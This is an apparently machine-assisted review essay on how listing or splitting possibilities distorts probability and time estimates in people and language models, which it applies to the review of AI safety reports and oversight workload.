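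There is some independent evidence of averaging. Rottenstreich and two colleagues described an outspoken, socially conscious woman called Linda, and people found more support for "Linda is a journalist" than for "Linda is a journalist or a realtor". This ordering violates the rules of probability, since every journalist is also "a journalist or a realtor". The effect disappeared when the question was about a randomly chosen American. Hadjichristidis and colleagues suggest that people average when they judge how well a case fits a description, and add when they estimate how often something happens.

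One objection to these results is that listing an example changes the question. "Horses or some other types of pets" might suggest that the experimenter means large animals kept outdoors, in which case a lower answer could be correct. Hadjichristidis and colleagues tried to prevent this reading by stating the alternative in every version ("as opposed to loving all pets"). The later study of diverse examples shows that this precaution doesn't always work.

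If readers of a safety report respond as these students did, a critic who lists only far-fetched ways the report could be wrong may make them more confident in it than if they had seen no list. The added confidence would be a mistake if the list told them nothing new, but reasonable if they took the weak list as a sign that the critic had looked hard and found nothing better.

### Similar and diverse examples

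The examples in a list can also matter as a group. Hadjichristidis, Geipel and Gopalakrishna Pillai asked Italians for the probability that a randomly chosen Italian businessman would travel to a European city in the next month. Some read "Warsaw, Budapest, Prague or some other European city" and others read "Warsaw, Marseilles, Helsinki or some other European city". Other students had rated the two sets of cities as about equally typical and equally likely, but the cities in the first set are all in one part of Europe.

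Across 12 items, people gave an event a higher probability when it was described with three diverse examples than with three similar ones. The difference was about six percentage points in a pilot with 86 people and five in a repetition with 131. The pilot also had a group that saw no examples, and its average fell between the other two, but the groups were too small to establish how either list compares with no list.

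Another experiment tested whether people had understood the categories differently. They read a prediction such as "Maria went on vacation to Austria, Germany, Switzerland or some other European country", then decided whether various facts, such as a holiday in Denmark, would support it. For three of the 12 items, all with vague categories such as a present for one's mother, the people who had read similar examples excluded more cases that belonged to the category. The other nine items had clearer categories, and people still gave the diverse lists higher probabilities. People therefore sometimes misread the category even when the question states the alternative, but misreading doesn't seem to account for the whole effect.

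A final experiment used an unambiguous category, the tickets numbered above 50 in a 100-ticket lottery. Someone had bought all of them, so the chance of winning was exactly one half. One group rated the chance of winning with "57, 74, 89 or any other" of these tickets at 3.98 on a scale from 1 to 6, and another rated the chance with "70, 72, 74 or any other" at 3.68. The scale had no percentages, so we can't say which group was closer to the truth.

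The researchers expected diverse examples to raise probability judgments by bringing more of the category to mind. When they asked 494 people to name further cars or illnesses, those who had read diverse examples named items from slightly more subcategories (2.99 on average, compared with 2.76). But this difference did not explain their higher probability judgments, and the cause remains unknown.

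### Lists of unlikely causes

A list can also lower a probability judgment when it gives a small probability for each item. Karmarkar and Kupor found this in 13 experiments and named it the unlikelihood effect. *Who shows the Unlikelihood Effect* (Ingendahl, Woitzel and Alves, 2024) reanalyses those experiments and reports six new ones.

In the main scenario, everyone has a 58% chance of getting a flea bite that causes a new bacterial infection. One group reads that all of these infections come from one kind of flea. Another reads that they come from seven kinds, each accounting for 7 to 10 percentage points of the 58%. Both groups then use a slider to show how likely people are to get the infection. The correct answer is the same for both, but the group that reads about seven kinds gives lower answers on average.

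Karmarkar and Kupor proposed that small numbers make people think of reasons the outcome is unlikely. Ingendahl and colleagues suspected that some people miss the 58% or average the seven figures, which gives about 8%. Their reanalysis supports this for most of the experiments. Most people who read several figures answered close to the correct value, and a minority answered far below it. When Ingendahl and colleagues asked new participants to explain their answers, those who mentioned the 58% showed no effect.

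Making the arithmetic easier reduced the difference between the two groups. The difference was 0.70 standard deviations with the original wording and 0.23 when a pie chart was added. It disappeared when people first solved a similar problem, in which they had to add up the percentages of residents who owned each make of car.

The gap remained in other scenarios. In one, a lack of vitamin B12 harmed the immune system through 21 proteins, with percentages that added up to 96%, but participants weren't told the total. The gap was 1.39 standard deviations without a pie chart and 0.87 with one. Only eight of those who saw the 21 figures later reported the correct total. Another scenario had two causes, with probabilities of 46% and 40%, and everyone had read that the total was 86%. Even with a practice problem, there was a gap of 0.37. Poor arithmetic therefore explains much of the unlikelihood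 effect, but probably not all of it.

The effect occurs only when the listed parts have numbers, which is unusual in psychologists' unpacking experiments but common in risk reports. If a developer lists seven mutually exclusive ways for a safeguard to fail, each with a probability of 3%, the total probability is 21%, but a reader who averages the numbers instead of adding them will estimate 3%.

### Opposites that add up to less than one

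In the previous section, the separate probabilities added up to more than the probability of the whole, except when there were only two possibilities. When they add up to less, the judgments are called superadditive. Macchi, Osherson and Krantz reported in *A note on superadditive probability judgment* (1999) that this happens under certain conditions. According to Hadjichristidis and colleagues (2001), the 1999 study found it with pairs of opposite possibilities that had little evidence in their favour.

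Macchi and colleagues attribute totals both above and below one to the way people gather supporting evidence. A total could fall below one if, for example, one person judges whether an obscure river is longer than another, and a second person judges whether it is shorter. Neither knows anything that supports the possibility they were asked about, so both give it a low probability. Each has noticed the lack of evidence for that possibility but overlooked the equal lack of evidence for its opposite.

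Low totals have also appeared outside these experiments. *Instruction in information structuring improves Bayesian judgment in intelligence analysts* calculates an average total of 0.916 from an earlier study in which the same people judged both opposites. (Some psychologists call such totals subadditive, but support theory uses that term for the opposite pattern.) A supervisor who asks one reviewer how likely a safety report is to be right and another how likely it is to be wrong can therefore get two answers that are both too low, particularly if neither knows much about the subject.

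### Random errors that all push one way

Some of these patterns could arise even if people followed the rules of probability but made random mistakes. *Surprisingly Rational* (Costello and Watts, 2012) proposes a model in which a person estimates how likely an event is by recalling episodes and counting those in which it happened. The person has a small probability d of misreading each episode, either counting the event when it didn't happen or missing it when it did.

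Suppose the event occurred in a fraction p of the episodes. The person correctly counts a share (1 − d) of these, and wrongly counts a share d of the rest, so the average estimate is

p(1 − d) + (1 − p)d = (1 − 2d)p + d

With d = 0.1, the average estimate is 0.8p + 0.1, so an event with a probability of 0.05 gets 0.14 and one with a probability of 0.95 gets 0.86. Random mistakes raise the estimates for rare events because more episodes can be wrongly counted than missed. They lower the estimates for common events for the opposite reason.

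If someone judges n branches separately, and exactly one of them must be true, the correct probabilities add up to one. The average estimates add up to

(1 − 2d) × 1 + nd = 1 + (n − 2)d

With d = 0.1, the model's probabilities for four branches add up to 1.2, while those for two add up to exactly 1. The model therefore produces both the excess for several possibilities and binary complementarity without assuming that people neglect the alternatives.

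When n branches make up an event that might not happen, the sum of their estimates exceeds the direct estimate for the event by (n − 1)d. The three ways the safety report's argument could fail had probabilities of 0.1, 0.09 and 0.081, or 0.271 in total. With d = 0.1, a judge would on average estimate them at 0.180, 0.172 and 0.165, which add up to 0.517. Asked directly for the probability that the argument fails, the same judge would give 0.317. Both answers are too high, but the error is more than five times as large when the parts are added.

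Costello and Watts tested the model with a combination of questions in which the mistakes should cancel. For any two events A and B, the rules of probability require that

P(A) + P(B) − P(A and B) − P(A or B) = 0

Suppose the probability of rain is 0.3, of wind 0.5, of both 0.2 and of at least one 0.6. With d = 0.1, the average estimates are 0.34, 0.50, 0.26 and 0.58. Three of the four are wrong, yet 0.34 + 0.50 − 0.26 − 0.58 is still zero. In two experiments, people's answers to such questions were individually biased, but combining them in this way gave an average very close to zero. That result would be a strange coincidence if people were using rules of thumb unrelated to probability.

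### Judging from a few imagined cases

A related theory, the Bayesian sampler, assumes that people judge probabilities from a small number of imagined cases rather than from misread memories. *The Bayesian Sampler* gives an example of how much these judgments can depend on which cases come to mind. People estimated that four pages of a novel contain more seven-letter words ending in "-ing" than seven-letter words with "n" as the sixth letter. Every seven-letter word ending in "-ing" has "n" as its sixth letter, but words ending in "-ing" are easier to think of.

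A person who imagines only one or two cases would often conclude that an event is certain or impossible. The theory assumes that people correct for this by answering as if they had also seen a few cases on each side. If they imagine N cases, the event happens in S of them, and they add b cases on each side, their answer is

(S + b) / (N + 2b)

With N = 8 and b = 1, someone who imagines the event happening in two of the eight cases answers 3/10 instead of 2/8. The average answer over many judgments is 0.8p + 0.1, the same as in the noise model with d = 0.1. In general, b/(N + 2b) replaces d, so the excess should shrink as people imagine more cases. With 18 cases, the total for four exhaustive branches falls from 1.2 to 1.1.

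The two models predict the same average answers, so only the scatter of the answers can distinguish them. In Costello and Watts's model, the scatter doesn't depend on how probable the event is, whereas the sampler's imagined cases should produce more scatter for events of middling probability than for very rare or very common ones. *The Autocorrelated Bayesian Sampler* (Zhu, Sundh and colleagues, 2023) cites four experiments that support the sampler's prediction about how this scatter relates to the average.

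Zhu and colleagues add the assumption that each imagined case resembles the one before it, so where people start affects which cases they consider next. An atypical example in the question starts them among unlikely cases, and they may answer before reaching likelier ones. This explains why mentioning horses lowered the judgment about Sarah. It also predicts that an example will raise the judgment if it starts people among likelier cases than they would have found alone. Zhu and colleagues say that typical examples raise judgments, but Sloman and colleagues found no effect from them. The theory can fit either result, depending on where people start when the question names no example.

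### Starting from equal shares

Each explanation so far starts from what the judge knows or imagines about the event. In *Subjective probability assessment in decision analysis* (2005), Fox and Clemen argue that people also rely on the number of categories. A person dividing 100% among several categories starts with equal shares, then adjusts towards what they know, but not far enough. Their answer therefore depends on how the possibilities are divided, an effect called partition dependence.

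We can write this as a weighted average, the form used in *Interior Additivity and Subjective Probability Assessment of Continuous Variables*. If there are k categories, the evidence supports a probability p for one of them, and the equal shares have a weight of 0.3, the judged probability is

0.7 × p + 0.3 × (1/k)

Suppose a reviewer knows that a safety report's conclusion is wrong and has to say why. One form has three branches: faulty tests, an incomplete list of routes to harm, and any other reason. Another form splits "any other reason" into three named reasons and a smaller catch-all, which makes six branches.

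| Reason | What the evidence supports | Form with three branches | Form with six branches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty tests | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.40 |
| Incomplete list of routes | 0.20 | 0.24 | 0.19 |
| All other reasons together | 0.30 | 0.31 | 0.41 |

On the longer form, the equal shares add 0.05 to each of the four branches that make up "all other reasons", for a total of 0.20 instead of 0.10. The reviewer's answers add up to one on both forms, so checking either form alone for incoherence would reveal no error.

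A question's wording can suggest categories without listing them. In 2003, Fox and Rottenstreich asked some people for the probability "that Sunday will be hotter than every other day next week", which suggests two categories (it will or it won't). They asked others for the probability "that the hottest day of the week will be Sunday", which suggests seven. Across this and two similar questions, 49% of people who saw the wording that suggested many categories gave exactly the equal share, compared with 19% of those who saw the other wording.

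More categories can also raise an answer. When people were asked whether the hottest day of the week would fall between Monday and Friday, their average answer was 0.61 with wording that suggested two categories and 0.72 with wording that suggested seven days. Dividing the probability equally among the categories would give 0.50 and 0.71. Without a weather forecast, each day is about equally likely to be the hottest, so the finer division made judgments more accurate both when it raised them and when it lowered them. There is no similar reason to expect the branches of a safety argument to be equally likely.

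The effect persisted even when people knew something about the case. People read part of a recommendation letter for one of 100 applicants competing for ten jobs. The median probability that she would get an offer was 0.40 with one wording and 0.23 with the other. Ding and Feldman (2025) repeated most of these experiments with 603 Americans in *Revisiting partition priming in judgement under uncertainty*. They found the effect again for the weather questions, a sports league and the job applicant, but not consistently for a question about share prices or a bet on the same shares. The effects were mostly weaker than in the original experiments. In *Understanding probability assessments with partitioned framing* (Espinosa, 2025), one effect matches the original in size, seven are smaller but go in the same direction, and two can't be distinguished from zero. *Partition priming in judgments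 of imprecise probabilities* found partition dependence even when people could give a range of probabilities instead of a single number.

### Observations that separate the explanations

The explanations lead to different predictions about the three situations that matter most for oversight: when a judge answers one question that contains a list, sees a single branch, or has a list of only weak branches.

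| Explanation | One question with a list | One branch alone | A list of weak branches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Support theory | Same or higher | Too high if it has several alternatives | Same or higher |
| Narrow reading of categories | Same if the examples are typical | No prediction | Lower |
| Random errors | Same | Too high if unlikely, too low if likely | Same |
| Imagined cases that resemble one another | Higher or lower, depending on the example | Too high if unlikely, too low if likely | Lower |
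| Equal shares | Higher if the judge counts each item as a category | Pulled towards one half | Higher if the judge counts each item as a category |

Weak examples are the best test of these explanations. People gave lower answers when horses were added to the question, and neither support theory nor the equal-shares account can explain why. The noise model can't either, because it assumes that people count episodes of the same event however the question describes it. The result would be explained if people read the category narrowly, or if they imagined a chain of cases that started in the wrong place.

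The noise model also has trouble explaining the size of some totals. The largest average total it allows for four exhaustive branches is 2.0, and that requires d to be 0.5, which would make people's memories no better than coin tosses. The totals for a student's four possible majors ranged from 1.42 for the physics course to 2.18 for the statistics course. With the same number of branches, the model could produce this difference only if people made many more mistakes about statistics students. The extended form of support theory attributes the difference to the strength of the evidence for each major.

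Totals below one are a problem for most of the explanations. Support theory's formula, the noise model and the Bayesian sampler, at least in their standard versions, all make the judged probabilities of two opposites add up to exactly one. Macchi and colleagues found that the total can fall below one when people know little that favours either possibility.

Equal shares best explain why many people answer exactly 1/7 when asked about Sunday, because random errors or a handful of imagined cases would rarely produce that figure. The equal-shares account fits less well with the judgments of the doctors who assessed the actress's abdominal pain. Under that account, the two diagnoses on both lists should have lost the same number of percentage points when the list grew from three options to six. Gastroenteritis lost far more than ectopic pregnancy, though the groups were small. The account also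 assumes that people divide up a fixed total, which they don't always do. In *Medicine in words and numbers*, participants could see every option in a complete set of diagnoses, yet their probabilities added up to more than 100%, and the excess was larger for longer lists.

No single explanation covers all of these results, and several processes may affect the same judgment. A doctor rating six diagnoses could start by giving each an equal probability, be reminded of a condition, and then make random errors in each rating. When the list is inside a single question, the direction of the effect depends on whether the items are forgotten or familiar, likely or far-fetched, and similar or diverse.

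## Breaking up tasks: estimates of time, effort and quantity

Most of the experiments on probability asked questions with no right answer, so they rarely show whether a list makes a judgment more accurate. Estimates of how long a task will take are easier to check, because someone can do the task and time it. People usually underestimate that time, so listing the steps could make their estimates more accurate if it leads them to give longer ones.

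### The planning fallacy

In 1979 Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky described the planning fallacy, in which people underestimate how long a task will take them even though they know that similar tasks took longer. Buehler, Griffin and Ross (1994) characterise it as optimism about the task at hand combined with fairly pessimistic beliefs about such tasks in general. In one of their studies, students predicted that they would finish their undergraduate theses in 33.9 days on average, but they took 55.5. When asked how long they would take if everything went as badly as possible, they predicted 48.6 days on average, which was still too short.

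Kahneman and Tversky's explanation is that people take an "inside view", imagining the steps of this particular task and ignoring how long similar tasks took. Other psychologists think people do use their past experience but remember it inaccurately. Hadjichristidis, Summers and Thomas note in *Unpacking Estimates of Task Duration* that both explanations have some support.

The fallacy affects some estimates more than others. Wiese, Buehler and Griffin (2016), in *Backward planning*, distinguish the time someone spends working on a task from the date they finish it. Predictions of the finishing date are more prone to optimism, because that date also depends on interruptions, competing work and procrastination. Someone who correctly estimates that a safety report will take six hours to review may still deliver the review a week late.

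If people underestimate because they forget some of the steps, listing the steps should help, but it won't correct for interruptions unless someone thinks to list those too.

### Listing the steps before estimating

Kruger and Evans (2004) applied support theory to the planning fallacy in *If you don't want to be late, enumerate*. They reasoned that people don't naturally break a task down in enough detail.

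They tested this with four kinds of task:

- **Christmas shopping.** Some participants predicted how many days they would need. Others first listed the people they planned to buy gifts for, and they predicted more days on average.
- **Formatting a document.** Participants estimated how long it would take to make a plain text match a formatted copy. Some first listed the subtasks, such as adding italics, punctuation and special characters.
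- **Getting ready for a date.** Participants imagined that they had met someone attractive in a coffee shop, had arranged to have dinner at an expensive restaurant and had the afternoon free to prepare.
- **Preparing food.**

Listing a task's components generally led to longer estimates, which were closer to the time people actually took. The effect was weaker for tasks with few components. This fits the explanation that people forget steps when they estimate, since a simple task has few to forget.

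However, Peetz, Buehler and colleagues point out in *Bigger Not Better* that people in these experiments always underestimated to begin with, so anything that raised their estimates would have reduced the error. Kruger and Evans therefore could not tell whether listing the steps helped people notice what they had missed or simply made every estimate larger. Some evidence favours the second explanation. If the lists had reminded each person of the particular steps they had forgotten, the estimates should have become better at predicting who would take longer than whom, but they usually didn't.

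### Adding up estimates for the segments

Kruger and Evans asked people for one time estimate after the list of subtasks. Forsyth and Burt (2008) asked people to allot time to each subtask and added up the answers. In all three of their experiments, the total was larger than the time people allotted to the task as a whole, which they call the segmentation effect. Similarly, when people judge the probability of each branch of an event separately, the sum tends to be larger than the probability they give the whole event.

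Rounding could produce such an effect, because someone who rounds every subtask up to the nearest five minutes adds a little each time. To test this, people in the third experiment marked their estimates on a time line instead of giving numbers. The effect remained, so rounding probably doesn't explain it.

Another possible reason is that people tend to overestimate short tasks and underestimate long ones. Suppose a reviewer's average estimate for a task that really takes t minutes is

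5 + 0.8t

A 60-minute review then gets an estimate of 53 minutes. If the reviewer splits it into three 20-minute steps, each gets 21 minutes and the total is 63. With six 10-minute steps, each gets 13 and the total is 78. In general, splitting a task of T minutes into n equal steps gives a total of

5n + 0.8T

The total is correct only when each step takes 25 minutes. It is too low when the steps are longer and too high when they are shorter. These numbers are invented, but any reviewer who underestimates long steps and overestimates short ones can turn an underestimate into an overestimate by splitting the task finely enough.

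In two experiments with office work, splitting a task into parts raised people's time estimates but improved them only in the second experiment. In the first, people estimated the time for six small jobs, such as delivering letters, making phone calls and proofreading. One group gave a single estimate for the first three jobs together and separate estimates for the other three, while a second group did the reverse. People tended to overestimate these jobs. Their single estimates were 2% and 5% too high for the two sets of jobs, and their separate estimates were 9% and 10% too high. In the second experiment, people tended to underestimate. Their single estimates were 13% and 26% too low, while their separate estimates were exactly right for one set and 8% too low for the other.

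### When a bigger estimate is a worse one

Peetz and her co-authors tested the same idea with spending predictions. Students often underestimate what they will spend in a week but are usually more accurate about a single event, so the researchers could compare the two situations. In each study, some participants listed their expected expenses before predicting the total, and the others listed them afterward. Everyone later reported what they had spent.

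| What people predicted | Predicted, no list first | Actual | Predicted, list first | Actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A week (first study) | 83 | 131 | 170 | 173 |
| A weekend | 60 | 73 | 117 | 79 |
| A vacation | 416 | 489 | 624 | 517 |
| A week (last study) | 112 | 150 | 179 | 180 |
| An event of their choice | 48 | 51 | 105 | 80 |

The figures are average amounts in dollars. Listing the expenses removed almost all of the error for both weeks, but it turned a modest underestimate into a larger overestimate for the weekend, the vacation and the event.

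People's lists were often wrong even when their totals were right. In the first study, which had 64 participants, people expected to buy 3.8 things on average and bought 3.6, but only 1.8 of the things they bought had been on their list. They left out about as many purchases as they wrongly included. Listing also didn't consistently help to predict who would spend more. In the last study, the correlation between predicted and actual spending rose from 0.41 to 0.71 for the week but fell from 0.80 to 0.19 for the weekend.

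Oddly, people who made the list first also spent more in every study. A high forecast may make a large bill seem acceptable, or the groups may have differed by chance. If forecasts do affect spending, some of the accuracy in the two weekly studies came from people spending more because they had predicted more. Estimates of working time could have a similar effect, because a reviewer who has set aside ten hours may use all ten.

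### Long steps, short steps, first steps and last steps

Kruger and Evans let people write their own lists of steps, but Hadjichristidis, Summers and Thomas chose the steps themselves and so could test whether a list's contents matter. Listing some steps lowered the estimate, as listing unlikely examples did in the probability experiments.

In the first experiment, 152 students at the University of Trento estimated how long they would take to format a dictionary entry. All of them could see both the plain text and the formatted version, so mentioning a step gave them no new information.

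| Step mentioned in the question | Average estimate |
|---|---|
| Adding italics and boldface | 6.2 minutes |
| None | 8.5 minutes |
| Adding special phonetic characters | 12.7 minutes |

After adjustment for computer skills, the decrease in estimates from the quick step was statistically significant, but the increase from the slow step was not. Nobody actually formatted the text, so we don't know which group's estimates were most accurate.

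The position of a step can matter too. Another 101 students imagined that they had just been jogging and had to get ready for a date. Some read a question that mentioned taking off their jogging clothes, the first step, and others read one that mentioned putting on the clothes they had chosen, the last step. After estimating the total time, everyone listed the activities they had thought of and gave a time for each.

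| Step mentioned | Total estimate | Activities listed | Minutes per activity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taking off jogging clothes | 74 minutes | 5.8 | 13.6 |
| None | 58 minutes | 3.7 | 12.9 |
| Putting on the chosen clothes | 49 minutes | 4.6 | 8.7 |

These averages give men and women equal weight, although about four fifths of the students were women. Undressing takes only about four minutes, so it can't explain a 25-minute difference between the first and last groups. Forgetting doesn't explain it either, because people who read about the last step listed slightly more activities than those who read about none, but allowed less time for each. Hadjichristidis and colleagues suggest that people who start from the last step treat everything before it as if it were already over, and imagine it less fully. In a follow-up with 67 people in Leeds, those who read about the first step reported picturing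 the preparations in more detail (an average of 7.3 compared with 5.6 on an 11-point scale).

These experiments used steps that people wouldn't normally list separately. When the question mentioned a more typical step, either taking a shower or getting dressed, the differences between groups were not statistically significant, and Hadjichristidis and colleagues conclude that typical steps have no effect. That conclusion may be too strong, because the experiment had only 125 participants and could easily have missed a real increase. The average estimate was 49 minutes with no step mentioned, 65 with the shower and 58 with getting dressed.

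A planning method that also begins at the end had the opposite effect. In backward planning, people write down the final step first and work back to the present. Wiese and colleagues compared it with planning forwards and with planning in no particular order. In one of their four experiments, 232 students planned for a date using a timeline divided into half-hours. In all four, backward planners predicted that they would finish later, and in the one that recorded actual finishing times, their predictions were less biased. The two findings are compatible because backward planners wrote down every step, whereas the students in Trento read about only one, and because the main prediction in Wiese's experiments was when people would finish rather than how long they would work. Backward planning may also draw attention to obstacles and interruptions, which an ordinary list of steps leaves out.

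### Failures and reversals

Several attempts to reduce the planning fallacy by splitting up tasks have failed. Wiese and colleagues cite two 1997 papers, one by Byram and one by Connolly and Dean, in which strategies similar to Kruger and Evans's did not work. Huang (2021) asked workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small jobs, to unpack a to-do list. The workers did unpack it, but Huang found no evidence that this reduced the fallacy.

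Some of the variation may depend on how people think about the task. In five studies, Moher found that unpacking had less effect on estimates for tasks in the distant future (*Tempering optimistic bias in temporal predictions*). Moher attributes this to people thinking about distant tasks more abstractly, with fewer concrete steps in mind. In a conference poster, Carney (2023) reports that unpacking lengthens estimates only when the uncertainty is aleatory, meaning that it comes from chance rather than from a lack of knowledge. If that holds up, a list of subtasks would lengthen estimates more for a reviewer who worries about random delays than for one who thinks the right answer depends only on knowing the job.

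A detailed plan can even make people more optimistic. The essay *Planning Fallacy* describes a study in which one group wrote down exactly where, when and how they would do their Christmas shopping. They expected to finish more than a week before Christmas, while a group that made no such plan expected to finish about four days before. Both groups finished three days before, on average. Kruger and Evans's participants also thought about Christmas shopping in detail, but they listed the people who needed gifts, so they saw how much there was to do rather than a schedule in which everything went to plan.

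The most relevant evidence for technical work comes from software development, and it is inconsistent. In some projects, planners who used a checklist underestimated the time by 10% on average, compared with 38% for those who did not, though better-run projects may also be more likely to use checklists. But Moløkken found that software professionals who added up estimates of the parts were more optimistic than those who estimated the whole project. This may be because the parts of a new program are hard to foresee. A planner who adds up the known parts allows no time for the unforeseen ones, whereas one who compares the whole project with an earlier one includes the time that the earlier project's surprises took.

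*Decomposed Versus Holistic Estimates of Effort Required for Software Writing Tasks* (Connolly and Dean, 1997) asked advanced programming students to estimate their own working time, as ranges as well as single figures, for entire projects and for the subtasks. Some estimates were too optimistic and some too pessimistic, but nearly all the ranges were much too narrow. Almost half of the actual times fell in the top or bottom 1% of the students' estimated distributions, where only 2% should have fallen. Splitting the projects into subtasks did not widen the ranges, but a procedure that encouraged students to set generous upper and lower limits did. Listing the steps can therefore correct an average that is too low while people remain far too confident in their estimates.

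### Quantities that are hard to guess

Durations can usually be added, but many other estimates require multiplication. Suppose an AI company wants to know how many hours a year its staff would need to review suspicious conversations. Few people could guess the total, but they might do better by estimating the number of users, the conversations per user, the fraction that a monitor would flag and the time each review takes, and multiplying the four numbers.

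In *Judgmental decomposition: when does it work?*, MacGregor and Armstrong (1994) expected decomposition to help only with quantities that are both extreme (very large, for instance) and highly uncertain. When they reanalysed two earlier studies, decomposition improved accuracy on the nine problems that fitted this description, but not on the other six. In their own experiments, 280 people made 1,078 estimates for ten problems. Decomposition again helped with extreme and uncertain quantities, and often made the other estimates worse.

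This may be because of how errors combine. Suppose a person's direct guess is typically wrong by a factor of 100, but their estimates of the four components are each wrong by a factor of only 3. If the four errors are independent, they partly cancel, and the product is typically wrong by a factor of 3 to the power of √4, which is 9. If all four errors go in the same direction, the product is wrong by a factor of 3 × 3 × 3 × 3, or 81. Either way, the product is more accurate than the direct guess. But if the direct guess were wrong by a factor of only 2, it would be more accurate than the product in both cases.

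So splitting can help even when people have no tendency to guess too low, because it replaces one very uncertain number with several that people know more about. In the planning fallacy experiments, splitting helps in a different way, by correcting an error that most people make in the same direction. A company's staff could get the first benefit without the second if, for example, they know the number of users precisely but consistently underestimate the time per review.

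### Scenarios of political futures

Forecasts of political events combine the two problems, because people can check them later but have to express them as probabilities. In *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), the psychologist Philip Tetlock describes exercises in which experts judged the probability of broad outcomes for Canada and Japan, such as Quebec leaving Canada, and worked through more specific scenarios that could lead to them.

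Working through the scenarios made change seem more likely. The experts' probabilities for mutually exclusive outcomes added up to more than one, so their judgments became less coherent. Their judgments also became less accurate, because the scenarios raised the probabilities of many changes that did not happen, such as Quebec leaving Canada.

The effect was larger for the experts Tetlock calls foxes, who draw on many ideas, than for hedgehogs, who rely on one big theory, even though foxes were generally the better forecasters. Tetlock's explanation is that people willing to entertain many possibilities can give too much weight to too many of them.

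The result is the opposite of Kruger and Evans's, although both groups thought about a question in more detail. One reason is that probabilities, unlike durations, must add up to a fixed total. Every student in a class can underestimate how long their thesis will take, and longer estimates would then improve all their forecasts. But if an expert's probabilities for a complete set of futures already add up to one, raising all of them pushes the total above one. Scenarios could still help an expert who had underestimated the probability of change, if the expert also lowered the probability of the status quo to match.

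### Estimating the work of oversight

Supervisors need estimates of working time to decide how many outputs people can check. Suppose a team has 40 hours to review five safety reports. Its members guess that each report will take six hours, or 30 in total, so they accept all five. After listing the steps in a review, they raise the estimate to nine hours each, or 45 in total, and send one report elsewhere.

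The list raised the team's estimate from six hours to nine. If reviews really take ten hours, this brought the estimate much closer to the truth, and without the list the team would have had to rush or skip a review. If reviews take six hours, the list made the team expect a shortage of time that didn't exist. The shift is the same in either case, so only records of earlier reviews can show whether the list helped. Buehler and colleagues found that predictions became unbiased when the researchers prompted students to base them on how long similar tasks had taken. But a team about to review a new kind of AI output may have no similar tasks to draw on.

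Overestimating how long a review will take wastes some of the reviewers' time, whereas underestimating it may mean the review ends before anyone has examined the part that matters. A team might therefore reasonably choose an estimate that is a little too high, as long as it keeps its best guess separate from the safety margin.

Estimates of human working time can also affect how capable a model appears. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, rates models by the length of the tasks they can complete, measured in the time skilled people need. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), its researchers timed people on most tasks but relied on estimates for some. If these estimates are too short, a model that completes the tasks will seem less capable than it is. Listing the steps in each task might correct the estimates, but only if the researchers' first guesses were too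 low.

All the experiments described here tested people. To test whether splitting improves a language model's estimates of its own working time, researchers would have to get estimates for the same tasks both as a whole and step by step, then time the model's work. The model's initial estimate might be too high. If it has learned about durations mainly from descriptions of human work, it may estimate days for a program that it can write in minutes. It may also leave out time for failed attempts, since a plan usually lists each step once, even if the model will have to repeat some steps many times.

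## Whether language models show the same pattern

The experiments described so far tested people, but many oversight methods use models as judges. The argument for distortion therefore needs its second premise, that models respond to split questions as people do. This premise contains two claims, either of which could be true of a model without the other. The first is that models show explicit subadditivity, meaning the probabilities they give the parts separately add up to more than the probability they give the whole list. The second is that they show implicit subadditivity, meaning they give the list a higher probability than the packed description.

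### Early evidence

Zhu and Griffiths (2024), in *Incoherent Probability Judgments in Large Language Models*, asked GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and two sizes of Llama 2 for the probabilities of weather and political events in 2025. For 24 pairs of events, they asked about each event alone and about combinations such as "A or B" and "B and not A", with a separate prompt for each question. One of their checks tests explicit subadditivity. A day that is rainy or cold is either rainy, or cold without being rainy, and it can't be both of these. So the rules of probability require that

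P(rainy) + P(cold and not rainy) − P(rainy or cold) = 0

Like people, the models gave the parts probabilities that added up to more than the probability they gave the whole. The gap was smaller for larger models.

Zhu and Griffiths explain this with the Bayesian sampler, a theory in which a judge shifts every answer towards one half. The excess would then come from adding two shifted answers and comparing the sum with one shifted answer, so it would occur even if listing parts had no effect on any single answer. In the extreme case, a model that answered 0.5 to every question would have an excess of 0.5.

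The experiment therefore supports only the claim about explicit subadditivity, and only for long outdated models. The models were also told to reply with only a number, so they could not write out their reasoning.

### Ten questions about three labels

The closest current test is *Beyond Calibration*, which dates from September 2026. Its 160 items each have three possible labels, of which exactly one applies. In 100 items, the model reads two sentences and judges whether the second follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. In the other 60, it reads passages from a medical paper and judges whether they support answering a research question with yes, no or maybe. If we call the labels X, Y and Z, the ten questions about each item are:

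- three about a single label ("Is it true that the label is X?")
- three that deny a label ("Is it true that the label is not Z?")
- three that list two labels ("Is it true that the label is either X or Y?")
- one that asks which label applies.

"Not Z" and "X or Y" describe the same event, because one of the three labels must apply. A coherent model would give them the same probability.

The experiment compared two models. Jev, from the company TypeSafe, returns a probability instead of text. Qwen3.8-27B is an ordinary language model with public weights, and the researchers switched off its reasoning. For the nine yes-or-no questions, they measured how likely Qwen was to begin its reply with "yes" rather than "no", which is its first-token answer. For the question about which label applies, they did the same with the letters of the three options. For the questions about one label and those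 that deny one, they also had Qwen write out its probabilities.

Exactly one of three labels applies, so whichever label is correct, the probabilities for single labels must average one third, and the probabilities that one of the other two applies must average two thirds.

| Question | Correct average | Jev | Qwen, first token | Qwen, written out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "X" | 0.333 | 0.380 | 0.238 | 0.342 |
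| "Not Z" | 0.667 | 0.674 | 0.498 | 0.713 |
| "X or Y" | 0.667 | 0.624 | 0.435 | not asked |
| Total of the three single labels | 1 | 1.14 | 0.71 | 1.03 |

Jev's separate answers added up to more than one on 159 of the 160 items. Its separate answers for two labels also added up to more than its answer to a question that listed both, by 0.137 on average. This is explicit subadditivity, which people also show, although most of the excesses in the experiments on people were larger.

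Qwen's first-token answers are harder to classify. "X or Y" again received less probability than the sum for "X" and "Y" asked separately, by 0.041. But the probabilities for the three labels added up to only 0.71, and the total was below one on 132 items. The model answered "no" too readily to every kind of question, especially the lists.

For both models, the separate answers for two labels added up to more on average than the answers to the lists, but the sum was less accurate for Jev and slightly more accurate for Qwen. Jev's separate answers added up to 0.76 on average, while its answers to the lists averaged 0.62, which was closer to the correct average of 0.67. Qwen's separate answers added up to 0.48 and its answers to the lists averaged 0.44, both much too low. These averages don't show which method was better on a particular item.

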